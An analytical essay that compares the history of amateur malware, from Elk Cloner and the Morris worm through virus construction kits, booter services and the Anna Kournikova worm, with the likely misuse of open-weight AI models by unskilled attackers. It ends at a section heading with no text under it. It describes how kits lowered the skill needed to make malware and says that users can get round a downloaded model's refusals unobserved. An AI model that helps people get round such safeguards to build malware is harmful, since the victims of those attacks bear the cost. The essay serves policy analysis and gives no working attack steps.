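# What the history of amateur malware predicts about misuse of open-weight AI models

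## From hobby viruses to downloadable AI models

Malware is software that people write to harm, spy on or take over other people's computers. In the early 1980s, a few hobbyists wrote it, mostly to amuse themselves. By 2000, someone with almost no programming skill could download a kit that generated it, and later that decade criminals were renting out malware with customer support. AI developers now publish models that can write and run code, which anyone can download and use without the developer seeing what they do. The history of malware is the closest precedent for what happens when people can download a harmful capability instead of having to learn it, so it is worth comparing with AI in detail.

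A virus copies itself into other programs, disks or documents and spreads when people use them. A worm spreads across a network by itself, or by email when a recipient opens it. Writers of the time often used the two words interchangeably. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, calls what was clearly a worm a virus "in deference to popular use." An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A script kiddie is someone who attacks computers with tools made by others and has little understanding of how they work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of AI use among cybercriminals, describes script kiddies as a kind of apprentice, starting with other people's tools and gaining skill over time.

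### From Elk Cloner to rented crime

Rich Skrenta was in high school in 1982 when he wrote Elk Cloner, a virus for the Apple II. It was the first virus to spread among personal computers in the wild, meaning among ordinary users. When a computer started from an infected disk, the virus stayed in memory and copied itself onto other disks used in the machine. On the fiftieth start, it displayed a poem if the user pressed reset. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007), Skrenta called it "some dumb little practical joke."

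For *The Program with a Personality*, Levy and Crandall (2020) searched 9,368 disk images from online archives for Elk Cloner. About a quarter could have carried the virus, but none did. Archives hold what collectors chose to keep, so this is weak evidence about school disks in 1982. But it fits their explanation that so few people noticed the virus because it spread only as fast as people carried disks between machines, did little harm, and had effects that mostly looked like passing glitches. When Skrenta's maths teacher found the virus on a disk, he accused Skrenta of breaking into his office.

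Brain, a virus for the IBM PC, followed in 1986. Amjad Alvi, who repaired computers in Lahore, wrote it with his younger brother Basit, and the code included an address, a phone number and an offer of "vaccination." In TRT World's *The making of the first computer virus* (2019), Amjad recalls copying it onto a floppy disk for an organisation that was paying him badly, and telling the organisation not to pass the disk on. Somebody apparently did, and a few months after the brothers wrote the code, a journalist from a university magazine in Miami phoned them. By some estimates, Brain had spread to more than 100,000 computers by 1989, though nobody could count them. Amjad says the brothers wanted to track who was using their software and were also showing off, while GAO had heard that Brain was a warning to people who copied programs. Imitators followed quickly. According to TRT World, a US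 software trade group put infections at 3,000 in the first two months of 1988 and around 30,000 in the last two.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. The worm spread by exploiting flaws in two common network programs, guessing passwords, and using trust between machines. By the next morning it was on thousands of computers, though it erased nothing. *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms* (Chen and Robert) attributes the damage to accident and bugs. The worm kept reinfecting machines it already occupied, which slowed them enough for people to notice. A court convicted Morris in 1990.

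Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000. According to GAO, that number reportedly came from taking an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around online estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines and a cost between $100,000 and $10 million. A hundredfold range in the cost of the most closely studied outbreak of its decade is a good reason to be wary of any confident damage figure for the others.

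The response was hurried and disorganized. Sites disconnected from the network to keep the worm out, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. On 14 November the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team, later known as the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. It began with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, and had no power to compel anyone to act. About 300 similar teams eventually formed around the world.

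In the early 1990s virus writers met on bulletin boards, computers that callers dialled into by modem to swap messages and files, and formed groups such as Phalcon/Skism, RABID and NuKe. A student in Sofia ran a board from home that gave anyone who uploaded a new virus access to its whole collection of about 300. Writing a new virus was often easier than finding one. Construction kits, programs that assemble a virus from options the user picks, let people with little skill turn out hundreds more. Very few of these viruses spread. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999), a retrospective in an antivirus trade magazine, gives about 3,200 known viruses for October 1993 and 71 reported in the wild, or roughly 2 per cent.

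Email made malware spread faster. According to Chen and Robert, Melissa, a virus hidden in a Word document, mailed itself to 50 people from each victim's address book in March 1999 and reached 100,000 machines in three days. Love Letter spread in much the same way in May 2000, under the subject line "I love you," and included a feature for stealing passwords. In July 2001, the second version of Code Red, which could spread without anyone opening anything, infected more than 359,000 machines within 14 hours.

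From about 2003, more and more malware came from people who expected to profit from it. Chen and Robert, writing around that time, already saw worms that stole data or gathered captured machines to flood websites with traffic. The next step was crime-as-a-service, in which criminals sell or rent out tools, access and support, so the buyer needs little skill. According to Hughes and colleagues, it arose because the tools on sale were hard to use. A side trade grew up in helping customers run them, and eventually it paid better to sell the tool and the help together as a service. The work then split between groups that break in, others that rent out networks of hijacked machines, and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill who run whatever the software can't run by itself.

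### What a developer gives away with the weights

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer of an open-weight model puts those numbers online, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps them on its own servers and users send in requests. The difference matters for safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. A closed model's developer can notice suspicious requests and shut an account. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but afterwards it can't see how people use or modify the model.

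Either sort can work as an agent, which means it carries out a task over many steps by running tools and reacting to the results. Hughes and colleagues describe how this works in programming. The model writes a command, such as one to read or change a file. Ordinary software around the model finds and runs the command, and the cycle repeats. An attacker would therefore need this software as well as the weights, although much of it is also free to download.

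Published model weights have a lot in common with published hacking tools. Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them, as Amjad Alvi learned from one floppy disk. The maker also doesn't find out who is using them. Skrenta partly solved this by giving each batch of infected disks its own serial number, so that if he ever came across his virus again, he could tell which batch it came from. A developer who publishes weights gets little information beyond a download count.

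Models resemble the tools but not the viruses, because a virus copies itself, while a model sits on a disk until somebody runs it. The model itself therefore doesn't spread as Melissa did, by turning each victim into a sender, although a worm written with a model's help could.

An open-weight model is more worrying than a virus kit in some ways and less worrying in at least one. A kit did one job, while a model that drafts letters and debugs homework might also help with a break-in. Most people who download the model have no interest in breaking into computers, which makes its release much harder to object to. It also means that a would-be attacker can get a capable tool without visiting a criminal forum. A kit offered only the options on its menu, so a beginner whose virus didn't work was stuck or had to ask someone for help. A model can explain what went wrong, adapt the code to the particular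 machine and try again. However, the largest models are harder to run. Any ordinary PC of 1992 could run a virus kit, and small AI models run on a laptop, but the largest need several data-centre chips. Most amateurs would have to rent these, which usually leaves a customer record.

### Two expectations about cheap tools

What should happen to damage when a tool like this becomes free? It helps to write damage out as a product:

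damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × share of attempts that succeed × average loss per success

One expectation is that tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack will increase damage. Lack of skill had limited attacks, so the tools lead to more attackers and more attempts, and nothing in particular lowers the success rate or the damage per success. The rival expectation is that these tools increase attempts but not necessarily damage. Newcomers are less skilled than earlier attackers and go after the same easy targets, defenders learn to recognize the popular tools, and an attacker who breaks into a computer still has much to do before making money from it. If a tool brings in ten times as many attackers but the average success rate falls to a tenth of what it was, total damage stays the same.

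Hughes and colleagues use a scheme from earlier work by Anderson and others that makes the second view more precise. For a new kind of cybercrime to grow, some preconditions have to hold, people have to overcome the barriers to entry, and there has to be a way to scale up. Bottlenecks must not hold it back, and defenders have to be absent or ineffective. Growth eventually levels off, for instance because criminals compete for the same resources. Lack of skill is mainly a barrier to entry, so a tool that removes that barrier but leaves the bottlenecks should produce many beginners and little growth in crime.

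Their two scenarios for AI differ in a similar way. In "vibercrime," chatbots that write code make it easier to start, but the economics of crime stay roughly the same. In the "stand-alone complex," one person buys software that does roughly the work of a criminal gang and automates the whole business, including the dull administrative work that usually limits its size. The second scenario is much more serious because it would ease the bottlenecks. The early evidence they collected from underground forums is closer to the first.

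The early history of malware offers some support for each expectation. The tenfold rise in infections during 1988, after Brain had shown how it could be done, seems to fit the first. The count of 71 viruses in the wild out of 3,200 seems to fit the second. So does what defence officials told GAO in 1989, that writing a PC virus took only moderate programming skill and access to a PC. If writing a virus was already that easy, a lack of skill can't have been the main limit on damage.

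Someone who holds the first expectation can reasonably reply that the damage in this history was uneven. A few outbreaks account for most of what people remember, and at least one of them, the Morris worm, did its harm partly through a bug. If each attempt has a small chance of causing very great damage, then multiplying the attempts matters even when almost all of them fail, and a 2 per cent success rate is less comforting than it sounds. How much less depends on whether amateurs with borrowed tools ever cause the most damaging outbreaks, or whether only people who could have managed without the tools do.

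### What would break the comparison

People who argue from historical analogy reason that a cause produced an effect in an earlier period and is present again, so the effect should follow again. The argument fails when a cause that mattered in one period is missing in the other. It doesn't matter much whether the two periods look alike on the surface.

Malware itself offers an example of such a failure. In 1985, someone could reasonably have concluded from Elk Cloner, the only case available, that viruses on personal computers spread slowly and do little harm. By 1999 that conclusion was badly wrong. Viruses had spread slowly because people had to carry disks by hand, and email removed that limit.

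Predictions based on past malware can overestimate or underestimate the danger of AI misuse if they ignore why that malware succeeded or failed. When the Morris worm spread in 1988, the people on the internet mostly knew each other, and "doors were often left unlocked," William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who led the response, told Communications of the ACM. Nobody had the job of coordinating repairs either. A prediction about an AI-built worm that doesn't allow for both conditions will probably overestimate the danger. The many amateur viruses that failed can lead to the opposite mistake. If they failed because defenders were quick, or because there was no money in them, whatever amateurs make with a downloaded model may well fail too. But if they failed because their writers couldn't debug their own code, it may not, since debugging is one of the things these models do best.

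## Why people wrote malware, and why many stopped

How many people misuse a downloadable model will depend on their motives and how long those motives last, as well as on what the model lets them do. Much of the evidence about why hobbyists wrote malware comes from Sarah Gordon, a virus researcher who later worked at IBM. She spent much of the 1990s talking to virus writers, whom others at the time were calling maniacs, terrorists and sociopaths.

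### Gordon's four case studies

*The Generic Virus Writer* (Gordon, 1994) reports on a survey Gordon sent to 47 virus writers she knew of, 18 of whom filled it in. Another 43 people in the virus scene wouldn't do the survey but agreed to talk, and three sent hostile replies. She picked four people to study closely: a 16-year-old in high school, an 18-year-old student, an adult with a job, and a college student who had given up writing viruses. Viruses by all four had turned up in the wild. Almost everyone she dealt with was male, and in dozens of conversations she came across only two women with any direct involvement.

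To find out whether her subjects had unusual ethics, she used a scale by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who had followed people's moral reasoning over twelve years and sorted it into six stages. At stage 1, people think an act is wrong if it gets them punished, and at stage 2 they think it's right if it gets them something they want. At stage 3 they care about good intentions and what others think of them. At stage 4 they feel a duty to obey the law and keep society in order. At stage 5 they ask whether the rules are fair and serve everyone's welfare, and at stage 6 they follow universal principles of their own, though hardly anyone does so consistently.

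The stages describe how people reason, so Gordon cared less about her subjects' answers than about how they reached them. One question was about Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who steals a drug for his dying wife because the pharmacist charges ten times what it costs to make and won't let him pay later. The 16-year-old thought the theft was all right because "it was for a good cause," and Gordon put him at stage 2. The student, whom she put at stage 4, said Heinz should put his wife first but take his punishment if caught. The former virus writer argued that the law can't make exceptions for good thefts, though the sentence should be lenient. She put him at stages 4 and 5, above average for his age. The adult was at stage 4, which she considered a little low because the adults she had questioned who had never written a virus reasoned at stage 5.

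Gordon concluded that virus writers weren't a single type of person and that the younger ones had normal ethics for their age. The 16-year-old, the student and the former writer had all released viruses, but they also had rules of a sort. The 16-year-old called destructive code unethical and felt "almost sorry" for people whose machines caught his viruses. The student, who had read Kant, Mill and Aristotle, admired two well-known virus writers partly because their main viruses weren't destructive. When Gordon asked the former writer whether his viruses did damage, he said, "They can't be!"

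Gordon interviewed only four people, all of them willing to talk to a researcher at length. She found them through the scene, so she would have missed people who kept to themselves, and she couldn't check that everyone who replied had written what they said they had. Calling the 16-year-old normal also seems generous. By her own summary of Kohlberg, stage 2 accounts for 80 per cent of the moral judgements of ten-year-olds, and most criminals reason at stages 1 and 2. It is just as doubtful that the adult fell short, since she also writes that adult men are typically at stage 4 and only sometimes at stage 5. The study does show that some people who released viruses were fairly ordinary, and that their views about the Heinz dilemma poorly predicted what they did with their computers. Gordon made the latter point herself, citing research in which children's behaviour in one situation didn't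 predict their behaviour in another.

### Ageing out

Gordon reasoned that if the young writers were ordinary teenagers, they should stop as they grew up, much as teenagers stop breaking curfew. Criminologists call this ageing out. People often know that something is wrong some years before they reliably act on it, and the gap tends to close with age. She expected the student to stop very soon and the 16-year-old to stop gradually. The adult could easily carry on, because he had passed the age at which people usually stop. She checked on them in 1996 and reported again in 1999, in *Viruses in the Information Age*.

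| Subject in 1994 | Kohlberg stage | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| High-school student, 16 | 2 | By 1996 he was telling other writers that virus writing was wrong, but he still passed viruses on. In 1999 Gordon expected him to stop but couldn't yet say that he had |
| College student, 18 | 4 | Stopped by 1996 and went to work in the software industry |
| Adult with a job | 4 | Still distributing viruses in 1996. Gordon had lost touch with him by 1999 |
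| Former writer, at college | 4 to 5 | Had not gone back to it by 1999 |

Gordon's forecasts did well, but they are weak evidence for a general rule. One of the four writers had already stopped when the study began. Of the other three, she could confirm only that the student had stopped. She says she saw the same happen "time and time again" with other writers, but gives no count.

The reasons people gave for stopping are more useful than the numbers. The former writer said he no longer had time, that his output had been "directly proportional to my level of boredom," and that there wasn't much more to do with viruses once the novelty had gone. He also disliked the stigma. The student had told himself that his viruses would never affect ordinary users, until a user whose computer had been infected by one confronted him. After that he said publicly that writing viruses was wrong whatever the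 writer intended, and he held to that position when friends pressed him to start again. Fear of the law had little to do with these decisions. Gordon thought young people cared much more about what friends and family thought of them.

The scene survived because new teenagers arrived as older members left. Each new group argued, like the one before, that it was doing research, that information should be free, and that nobody had to download anything. The size of such a scene is roughly the number of people who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If 100 people join each year and stay for three years on average, the scene will have about 300 members at any time, even if every member eventually leaves. An easier tool can increase the number who join, and it may also change how long they stay, depending on why members leave.

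By 1996, Gordon was also meeting virus writers she hadn't expected from her earlier study. They were skilled adult programmers who kept quiet about what they had made. By 1999, the average age in one well-known group was 23, its oldest member was 33, and she had talked with virus writers in their forties. They were already adults, so she couldn't count on them to stop as they grew up.

Some adults had become virus writers almost by accident. Macro viruses are stored in documents and written in the simple programming language that office software provides for automating tasks. They were so easy to alter that ordinary users made new versions while trying to understand the old ones. People testing antivirus software also sometimes changed a virus to see whether the software would still detect it. Gordon suspected that adults were writing viruses partly because macro viruses were so easy to alter,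 and partly because of a growing feeling that experimenting with viruses wasn't so bad.

When a tool gets easier to use, it can attract people of any age who would never have put in the hours, not just more teenagers of the same kind. This is a concern for open-weight models because we can rely much less on those people to age out of misuse.

Gordon's long 1999 list of motives includes curiosity, politics, wanting to be one of the boys, marking a group's territory, and doing something because it was forbidden, but not money. One virus, Ivana, carried a declaration of love to a woman of that name. Some antivirus researchers had made matters worse by announcing that virus writers were too stupid to manage a particular trick, and soon afterwards a virus would appear that attempted it. One active writer, who admitted that he had lied about doing it for education, compared the habit to smoking.

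### From pastime to business

Rich Skrenta made no money from Elk Cloner, his virus that displayed a poem. From about 2003, more people found ways to make money from hijacked computers. Someone who controlled a botnet, a large group of these computers, could use it to send spam carrying advertisements, extortion attempts or more malware, or rent out spare capacity to people who didn't know how to build one.

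Stolen bank details were another source of income. Zeus, which appeared in 2007, collected them from infected computers while people were using their bank's website. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, reports that Zeus originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy, and buyers had to set it up for each bank they wanted to target. Then somebody leaked the source code, which made Zeus free, and the market for copies collapsed. This led people who understood Zeus to start charging a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it for customers who didn't. Open-weight models are also free, and a criminal who can't get one to work may well pay somebody who can.

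Booter services are perhaps the clearest case of a pastime becoming a business. For a fee, they carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Such attacks had become famous as a form of protest in which supporters of Anonymous, a loose activist movement, directed their own computers at one target. Splinter groups later used botnets to launch the same kind of attack for harassment or amusement. Some online gamers had always enjoyed spoiling the game for others, and they were willing to pay to knock an opponent offline, which booter services let them do without any technical skill.

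The top malware groups came to resemble companies. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors, many of whom work together in what amount to criminal firms. DarkSide, the group behind the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, was one such firm. Its business was ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

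Profit didn't replace the older motives everywhere. In 2023, young English-speaking hackers joined a Russian ransomware group in an attack that brought the MGM casinos in Las Vegas to a standstill. *The Dark Nexus Between Harm Groups and The Com* (Krebs on Security, 2024) reports that many young Western cybercriminals like them also belong to online groups that exist only to bully, stalk and extort vulnerable teenagers into hurting themselves. Those groups seem to have little to do with making money.

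### What lets a crime grow

Virus-writing groups came and went, while booters became a lasting market. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to explain such differences by treating cybercriminals as founders of technology companies, who face many of the same problems as other founders. It follows a crime through six stages, which Hughes and colleagues later applied to AI. Booters illustrate these stages well.

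Booters needed badly protected machines all over the internet, online payment services, and a large number of competitive gamers. Customers faced hardly any barriers, but an operator had to rent servers, build a website that took orders and payments, and find a source of attack traffic. The trade grew through resale. Large booters sold capacity to small ones, so a newcomer could open without building much. One operator told Collier and colleagues that 70 per cent of his power came from other sites.

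The main bottleneck was staff. The largest booters ran dozens of servers, hosting companies kept throwing them off, and few competent people were willing to keep moving and repairing the servers. When such a person left, the service got worse and customers went elsewhere. Defence was weak partly because individual customers' offences were too petty to interest the police, and the customers knew it. Police did later go after the services, including in a global operation whose effects *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured. Saturation sets in once rival booters compete for the same hijacked machines and customers.

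Criminals also can't go to investors or sell shares, so they have to fund wages and new products from profits. Anderson and his co-authors therefore compare a criminal start-up's finances to those of an ice-cream stall, in a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge.

An open-weight model lowers the barrier to entry for operators and gives them the results of research that a legitimate company paid for and they could never have financed. But it doesn't create more gamers with grudges, and it gives every competing booter the same advantage. Whether it relieves the staff shortage depends on how the staff spend their time.

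### The tedium of running a booter

Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters, and searched an archive of posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that most of the work was dull. Staff fixed servers, argued with hosting companies, apologised for downtime and helped customers who couldn't work the website. Forum moderators checked huge numbers of posts, often for nothing or for around $20 a month. When a user marvelled at how much they got through, one administrator replied, "We aren't skilled workers."

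Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* explains that renting out attacks cut the skill a customer needed to almost nothing, but also turned much of the work behind them into customer service and maintenance. Such undemanding work could be attractive at first, and one operator liked being able to sit in his chair, smoke weed and still make money. But the appeal tended to wear off. Another operator lost all motivation after almost a year because the work wasn't challenging enough, and a third said that running a booter was work "where you learn nothing new." The work didn't impress anyone either, because hackers admire technical skill and people notice maintenance only when something has broken.

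Burnout was thus the paid trade's own form of ageing out, though it didn't drive everyone out. Marcus Hutchins also got bored within a year with his botnets and his hosting business, with its many "whiny customers," but he was a talented programmer and went on to perfect his own malware. He turned to security work only later. Collier and colleagues consider him an exception, because few people in these jobs had the ability to move up.

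AI models could make burnout less likely to drive people out of crime. Few of these groups had automated their routine work, largely because they didn't know how. An agent that answers customers, moves a website to a new host and restarts servers overnight would remove much of the tedium, and with it a reason to quit. The early adoption that Hughes and colleagues found was mostly in this kind of work, along with fraud. Models could also make people like Hutchins less exceptional, by helping somebody who is sick of running a booter, and would once have dropped out, to write malware instead. Many probably wouldn't bother, since they had been attracted by how little effort a booter took.

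### Does skill bring restraint?

In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier gave a reason to worry about attackers who never have to learn anything. His essay appeared in The Guardian and then on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. It distinguishes skill, which people acquire by learning, from ability, which is what they can get done. For most of history the two went together. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told US senators that they could bring down the internet in half an hour. The claim was partly bravado, but whatever ability they had came from skill. Script kiddies had ability without skill, and AI is widening the gap between the two.

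Schneier worries that people can now gain dangerous skills without the moral education that used to come with them. Any doctor knows how to poison people, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives. He thinks murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their long training also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine are often outsiders to the profession who have never absorbed its rules.

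The virus writers Gordon studied don't fit this very well. They had acquired their skill slowly, and most of them reasoned about ethics roughly as well as other people their age, yet they released viruses. Unlike doctors, they had no professional training. They had taught themselves from other people's viruses, with some help from friends, so malware writers may never have had a professional code for AI to take away.

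Schneier could reply that virus writers did learn an ethical code, though not a very good one. The younger writers in Gordon's study disapproved of destructive viruses, and the student had learned some of that disapproval from writers he admired. It restrained them, but not enough to make them leave other people's computers alone. Later, people who rented out criminal services imposed rules on their customers. Collier and colleagues quote a booter operator who banned attacks on schools and the administrator of an online drug market who threw out anyone selling fentanyl. They did this partly to avoid police attention and partly because they believed in the rules. A downloaded model may refuse some requests, but no operator is watching for users who get around the refusals.

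Another possible reason so few doctors poison people is that medical training takes years, and somebody who is impulsive or mainly wants to hurt people is less likely to finish it, whatever the ethics lectures are like. Those who do finish have a career to lose. If this is the real explanation, Schneier is wrong about the cause but may still be right to worry, because people can use a free tool without years of training, a career to lose or lessons in ethics. Teaching ethics to AI users would then replace only a small part of the missing safeguards.

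Booters are a partial test of Schneier's argument, because they let unskilled people launch attacks years before anyone could download a capable model. As the argument would predict, there were soon many more attackers. Denial of service, which a few groups had used for political or personal reasons, became a mass market. Much of the demand came from people who wanted to win at video games. They had no professional conscience, but most of what they did was petty. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because booters sold only one kind of attack, and a customer who wanted to do something worse couldn't buy it from them.

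Schneier's picture of the past may also credit attackers with too much skill. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that reports call almost every cybercrime sophisticated because people have incentives to present very ordinary events that way. If most attackers already relied on tools they barely understood, AI is removing a skill requirement that had mostly disappeared.

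### Learning alone

People who learned to write viruses or run booters usually met others doing the same, and for many that was half the appeal. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to cybercrime value the community as much as the knowledge. If so, a model that supplies only the knowledge will attract fewer of them than its abilities suggest, and many will still join the forums.

Someone who learns alone avoids some bad influences. Other virus writers gave beginners encouragement, an audience and a group to belong to, and Gordon thought people took up virus writing partly because they needed the approval of these peers. The groups that Krebs on Security describes are a much worse influence on young hackers. A teenager who gets help from a model at home has less contact with such people.

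But friends also helped people stop writing malware. Gordon, following Kohlberg, believed that people's moral reasoning develops when they argue with others their own age and have to deal with their objections. Her student said he valued having friends who differed from him. Some objections were more self-interested. After investigators traced Melissa to its author in 1999, many virus writers wiped their hard drives and decided to lie low, and some were furious with him for bringing trouble on everybody else. A model can also object to a request, but its objections are easier to ignore than those of friends the user will see at school the next day.

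Gordon's interviews can't show whether the loss of encouragement or the loss of disapproval would matter more, because she found her subjects through the scene. The secretive adults of 1996 were the closest she came to solitary users. They didn't show their work to other writers, and she didn't expect them to stop. But they were skilled programmers, so they're a poor guide to what a bored 16-year-old would do with a model.

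Whether people who use AI to write malware work alone probably depends a lot on what they want. People who want status gain little by working alone, and a virus written by a model may not impress other hackers much. The former virus writer in Gordon's study so disliked unearned reputations that he wrote an exposé tracing where a better-known writer's code had come from. People who want money usually need others to help turn stolen data into cash, so they will keep meeting other criminals whether or not they use AI.

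AI models may make the most difference to people with a grudge or a passing curiosity, who need neither an audience nor business partners. Many of them will lose interest quickly. That used to be fairly good protection, because writing a virus took long enough that its author could get bored, find a job or meet a girlfriend before finishing. It protects less when a model can do most of the work in an afternoon. Other people also can't talk someone out of a project they don't know about.

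## How kits let unskilled people make malware

In July 1992 a virus writer who called himself Nowhere Man released the Virus Creation Laboratory (VCL), a construction kit with menus for choosing how a virus should spread and what it should do. He said it cut the work of making a virus from weeks to a few minutes. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*, part of a history of PC viruses, counts VCL as the first serious kit and says such programs let anyone who could use a computer write a virus.

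### What went in and what came out

*Virus Construction Kits* (Fuhs, 1994) describes kits that users controlled either through menus or through a configuration file, a short text file listing the features they wanted. Fuhs, a German security consultant, thought the kits' manuals were good enough "even for beginners and morons." The early kits produced only finished viruses. Later ones produced source code, the human-readable form of a program, usually with comments explaining what each part did. A beginner could change a few lines of the code to make a virus that the kit couldn't have made.

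| Kit | What the user supplied | What came out | How much the viruses varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCS (1990 or 1991) | A text message | A finished virus | Only in the message |
| VCL (1992) | Menu choices | A finished virus or commented source code | With the choices, and in how the virus encrypted itself |
| PS-MPC (1992) | A configuration file | Commented source code | With the settings, including the encryption |
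| G2 (1993) | A configuration file | Commented source code | Even when the settings were the same |

A group of German virus enthusiasts made the Virus Construction Set (VCS). Fuhs dates it to 1991, while Virus Bulletin (September 1992) gives 1990. After a certain number of infections, a VCS virus displayed a message from the kit's user and deleted two of the PC's startup files. Every virus from the kit was 1,077 bytes long and had the same code, so VCS effectively produced one virus with a customizable message.

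PS-MPC, the Phalcon/Skism Mass-Produced Code Generator, appeared within weeks of VCL. Users had to turn its source code into a working program themselves, which made it slightly harder to use than VCL. Its author, Dark Angel, followed it with G2 in January 1993. Virus Bulletin (1993) printed part of the G2 manual, in which he criticized earlier kits, including his own, because the same settings always produced the same virus and users had to download a new version of the kit to get a new feature. G2 kept its building blocks in separate data files that were easier to update.

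Dark Angel had made it easier to add options to a kit, but somebody still had to program each one. VCL's viruses could infect only one of the two common kinds of PC program file, and they didn't stay in memory after the infected program had finished. Elk Cloner had stayed in memory in 1982, but ten years later a VCL user who couldn't program had to wait for Nowhere Man to add that feature.

### Did VCL's viruses work?

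The Independent's *Nowhere Man offers computer virus revenge*, published in August 1992, warned that viruses could put lives at risk by infecting the emergency services' computers. In its issue of the same month, Virus Bulletin (1992) examined the viruses made with Nowhere Man's kit, VCL, and called them "extremely primitive". They often failed to hand control back to the program they had infected, which then stopped working properly and gave its owner good reason to suspect something was wrong. The magazine called the danger minimal and found the manual more interesting than the code. Nowhere Man claimed copyright in every virus made with VCL, forbade antivirus companies to analyse them, and offered technical support. He also begged users not to remove a five-byte label crediting the kit, complaining that he had spent months on it.

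Fuhs disagreed about the code, writing two years later that VCL "generates fully functional and stable viruses." But he gave no test results, and his verdicts are a little odd together. He thought PS-MPC produced better code than VCL, yet described PS-MPC's viruses as only "by and large" working and stable.

The magazine's account is more convincing because the magazine identified a specific fault, which turned up again. In February 1993 it described a new virus called VCL-Chuang as "flawed, like many other VCL-generated viruses" and warned that infected programs might hang or restart the machine. Both sides could be partly right if "functional" means only that the virus copied itself. But a virus that breaks the programs it infects will be noticed before it spreads far, and someone who made it by choosing options from a menu probably couldn't repair it.

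Even a poor kit could do harm when the attacker already had access to the victim's computers. Fuhs knew of at least one disgruntled employee who had made several viruses with kits and used them to infect the employer's computers. The attack worked without the viruses having to spread between strangers, and according to Fuhs, the company's security staff knew too little about kits to take precautions.

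### Why scanners caught kit viruses

Virus scanners in the early 1990s worked mainly by checking files for search strings, short runs of bytes that appeared in every copy of a virus but not in ordinary programs. Analysts had to take apart nearly every new hand-written virus to choose a string for it, but a single string caught every virus the VCS kit could make.

Viruses made with the VCL and PS-MPC kits were harder to detect, because they encrypted most of their own code and the encryption varied from one virus to another. In September 1992, Virus Bulletin called it impractical to cover all the kits' output with a single pattern. It expressed more concern than it had a month earlier, and raised the possibility of a disk arriving in the post with a thousand new viruses that somebody had made in a weekend.

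But the heuristic scanners available in September 1992, which looked for instructions typical of viruses in general, detected every virus that the two kits had produced. Checksum programs, which record what each file looks like and raise an alarm if it changes, caught them too. G2 raised new concern because its code varied more, but in August 1994 Fuhs still reported that all good scanners found kit viruses. The kits built each virus from large chunks of identical code, and the antivirus company F-Secure's *PS-MPC* entry describes that kit's output as "similar, easily detected viruses."

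A kit therefore saved work for defenders as well as for its users, because antivirus companies had to understand only one program even if a thousand people each used it to make a virus. Someone who could edit the source code could get around this, but the kits were meant for people who couldn't. Virus Bulletin's February 1993 issue lists 16 PS-MPC viruses that researchers had recently found or received. None of them appears among the infections that its British readers reported for September to November 1992.

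### The Anna Kournikova worm

Eight years later, a worm made with a kit caused one of the largest outbreaks of its time. On 11 February 2001, Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old from Sneek in the Netherlands, downloaded the kit, the Vbs Worm Generator, which a teenager in Argentina had written. He finished his worm within a few hours and posted it at about three that afternoon to a newsgroup, a public online discussion board.

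The worm spread as an email attachment disguised as a photograph of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. If someone opened it on a Windows computer and used Microsoft's Outlook email program, the worm tried to mail itself to everyone in their address book.

The worm spread around the world the next day. The CERT Coordination Center heard from more than 100 affected sites, and one email provider, Mail.com, blocked nearly 53,000 copies in 24 hours. Estimates of the number of infected computers ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions. Virus experts called it the biggest outbreak since Love Letter nine months earlier. The harm came from the flood of email and from businesses shutting down their mail systems as a precaution, since the worm didn't delete or corrupt anything.

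De Wit confessed online on 13 February, saying he had wanted to see whether people had learned anything from Love Letter. The next morning, after talking to his parents, he turned himself in to the police. At his trial in September, the FBI estimated that 55 firms had lost a total of about $166,000, but the court found its report too short on detail. The court also rejected his claim that he had meant no harm, because someone who worked in a computer shop and collected viruses should have known what would happen. He faced up to four years in prison but got 150 hours of community service because he was a first offender and had turned himself in. The court kept his CD-ROM of viruses.

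The mayor of Sneek had said he was willing to interview De Wit for a job in the town's computer department. The antivirus company Sophos objected that virus writers shouldn't be rewarded and that using a kit hardly showed programming talent.

Amateurs with borrowed tools can therefore cause very large outbreaks, at least by number of machines infected. It is harder to say how much the generator contributed to this one. It spared De Wit the programming, but Melissa and Love Letter had already made the method famous. The worm also depended on an email program that would send messages to a whole address book without the user's approval, and on many people wanting to see the picture. VCL's users had nothing like that in 1992. The later kit may have been better made, but it also appeared when a simple program could spread much further.

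### AOHell

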